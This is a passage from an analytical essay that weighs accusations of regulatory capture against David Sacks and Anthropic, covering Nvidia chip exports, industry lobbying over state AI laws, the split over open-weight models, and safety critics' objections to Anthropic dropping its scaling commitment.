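Some of Sacks's critics accuse him of the same thing. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* argued in October 2025 that he was "an active beneficiary" of regulatory capture. It cited Vultron, a startup that makes AI tools for government contractors. When Vultron announced $22 million in funding that July, its press release described Craft Ventures as "co-founded by White House AI adviser David Sacks". Vultron's chief executive told the Times that the company had secured the money before Sacks joined the government.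 Vultron was using his new job to advertise itself, which looks bad but is different from getting a favour.

The Times had stronger evidence about Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Sacks worked to remove restrictions on its foreign sales and negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates. Analysts estimated Nvidia could make as much as $200 billion from the sales. Some White House officials worried that China would get access to the chips. Sacks also argued for direct sales to China, and in meetings he repeated Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's view that America would win by spreading its technology everywhere.

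This resembles what James Kwak calls cultural capture. Hoffman said that none of Sacks's holdings benefited from the Emirates deal and that Sacks had formed his views by talking to many people, not just Huang. Agreeing with a company doesn't mean an official has been captured by it, and the same is true of legislators who side with Anthropic on a safety law.

The four tests for capture apply to Sacks as they do to Anthropic. He helped write the AI Action Plan and the order against state AI laws, so he clearly influenced policy. Nvidia gained a great deal, and Sacks may have gained something. Whether the public lost depends on whether chip exports strengthen America or arm China, and experts disagree about that as sharply as they do about AI safety. There is no public evidence that he knowingly put his investments ahead of the country.

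Some evidence also suggests that Sacks means what he says. Kahn noted that in 2023, before he had any government job, Sacks was already warning on his podcast that leading AI companies would push for rules only they could follow. He was investing in startups then too, so he had a financial interest, but he didn't invent the theory to punish Anthropic for opposing Trump. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who has lobbied against Sacks's policies, told NPR that Sacks's conflicts of interest weren't the main issue: "My bigger problem is his judgment."

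### Companies that agree with Sacks

Nvidia accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture before Sacks did. In August 2025, Fortune quoted an Nvidia statement that criticised Amodei's call for more regulation as "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source". Amodei wanted to limit Nvidia's sales to China, so Nvidia had an obvious reason to discredit him.

OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz spent months lobbying for the federal effort to override state AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, so it has much the same interests as Sacks. But OpenAI and Google are among the few companies that must meet all of SB 53's requirements, and they would probably have welcomed state laws that protected large AI companies from newcomers. Their lobbying therefore counts against the idea that the laws help big companies as a group, although a law could still suit Anthropic better than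 it suits Google. OpenAI's later support for the Illinois law weakens this evidence somewhat.

The companies split again over open-weight models in July 2026. Huang led an open letter that urged Washington not to restrict such models, and Google and OpenAI signed it. Anthropic was the only frontier company that declined to sign, Axios reported. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban and that less capable open models were "a public good", but he wanted tighter controls on what could make powerful models dangerous.

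Google and OpenAI also sell closed models, so restrictions on open ones would have helped them too, yet both signed. A company in Anthropic's commercial position therefore didn't have to stay silent. Anthropic's silence fits Sacks's suspicion that it wants to limit cheap competition, but it fits equally well with Anthropic being more worried about models that nobody can recall. The signers had their own interests too, since most AI developers depend on Nvidia for chips.

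### The criticism that Anthropic is too weak on safety

Many people who fear AI far more than Sacks does think Anthropic has done too little about the danger. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise never to train a model without adequate safeguards already in place, the central commitment of its self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Frontier Voices, Jared Kaplan told TIME that keeping unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Chris Painter of METR said the company had moved into "triage mode", and warned that danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

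When critics asked what would make Anthropic stop, the promise was the closest thing to an answer. Without it, outsiders have to rely more on the company's judgement at the time, when stopping would be most expensive.

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, criticised Anthropic as too weak on safety. Amodei defended the company's record by citing its "key role" in SB 53 and other state laws. That is a fair answer to anyone who says Anthropic has done nothing for regulation, but a weaker one to complaints about the federal bill it was circulating that month, because helping to pass a good law doesn't show that the company's own bill is good.

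The prospectus gave these critics more material. Nolan stressed how unusual it was for a company to tell investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business. He also wrote that its core business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that the company would not slow frontier development on its own. His reading of the prospectus, like Amodei's softer line on jobs before the share sale, is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings were meant to attract money.

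On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the promise Anthropic had dropped in February. The Next Web reported that signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

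People with such different views could sign because the complaint about hypocrisy doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks AI is mostly harmless and someone who expects a catastrophe can both object that Anthropic doesn't act as though it believes its own warnings. This criticism is compatible with Sacks's, but the range of signers isn't evidence that he is right about the warnings, since many of them think the warnings are too mild.

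Sacks and the safety critics can't both be right about the same risk. Anthropic can't, for example, be both exaggerating and playing down the chance that AI will escape human control. But Sacks and the critics could each be right about a different risk, for instance if Anthropic overstated the threat to office jobs and understated the threat from AI that improves itself.

Sacks's and the critics' complaints about Anthropic's federal bill are only partly compatible. Sacks thinks it would cover too many companies, while the critics think it might not stop a dangerous model. Both could be right if the bill required a lot of paperwork from small companies and prevented very little harm, but the lax audits the critics complain of would mean less paperwork.

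A weak federal law could still be corrosive capture if it replaced stronger state laws to suit Anthropic. Sacks would find it awkward to make that charge, because he too wants a light federal law that overrides state laws.

Anthropic's decision to break its promise in February counts against Sacks's September 2025 description of it as a company of doomers determined to slow AI, since such a company would have kept the promise or made it stricter. The decision fits the commercial strategy he alleged that October much better, because Anthropic gave up a burdensome limit on itself while continuing to ask for laws that would bind its competitors. It also fits a company that sincerely fears AI but thinks stopping alone would only give the lead to someone less careful, and Kaplan would have given the same explanation in either case.
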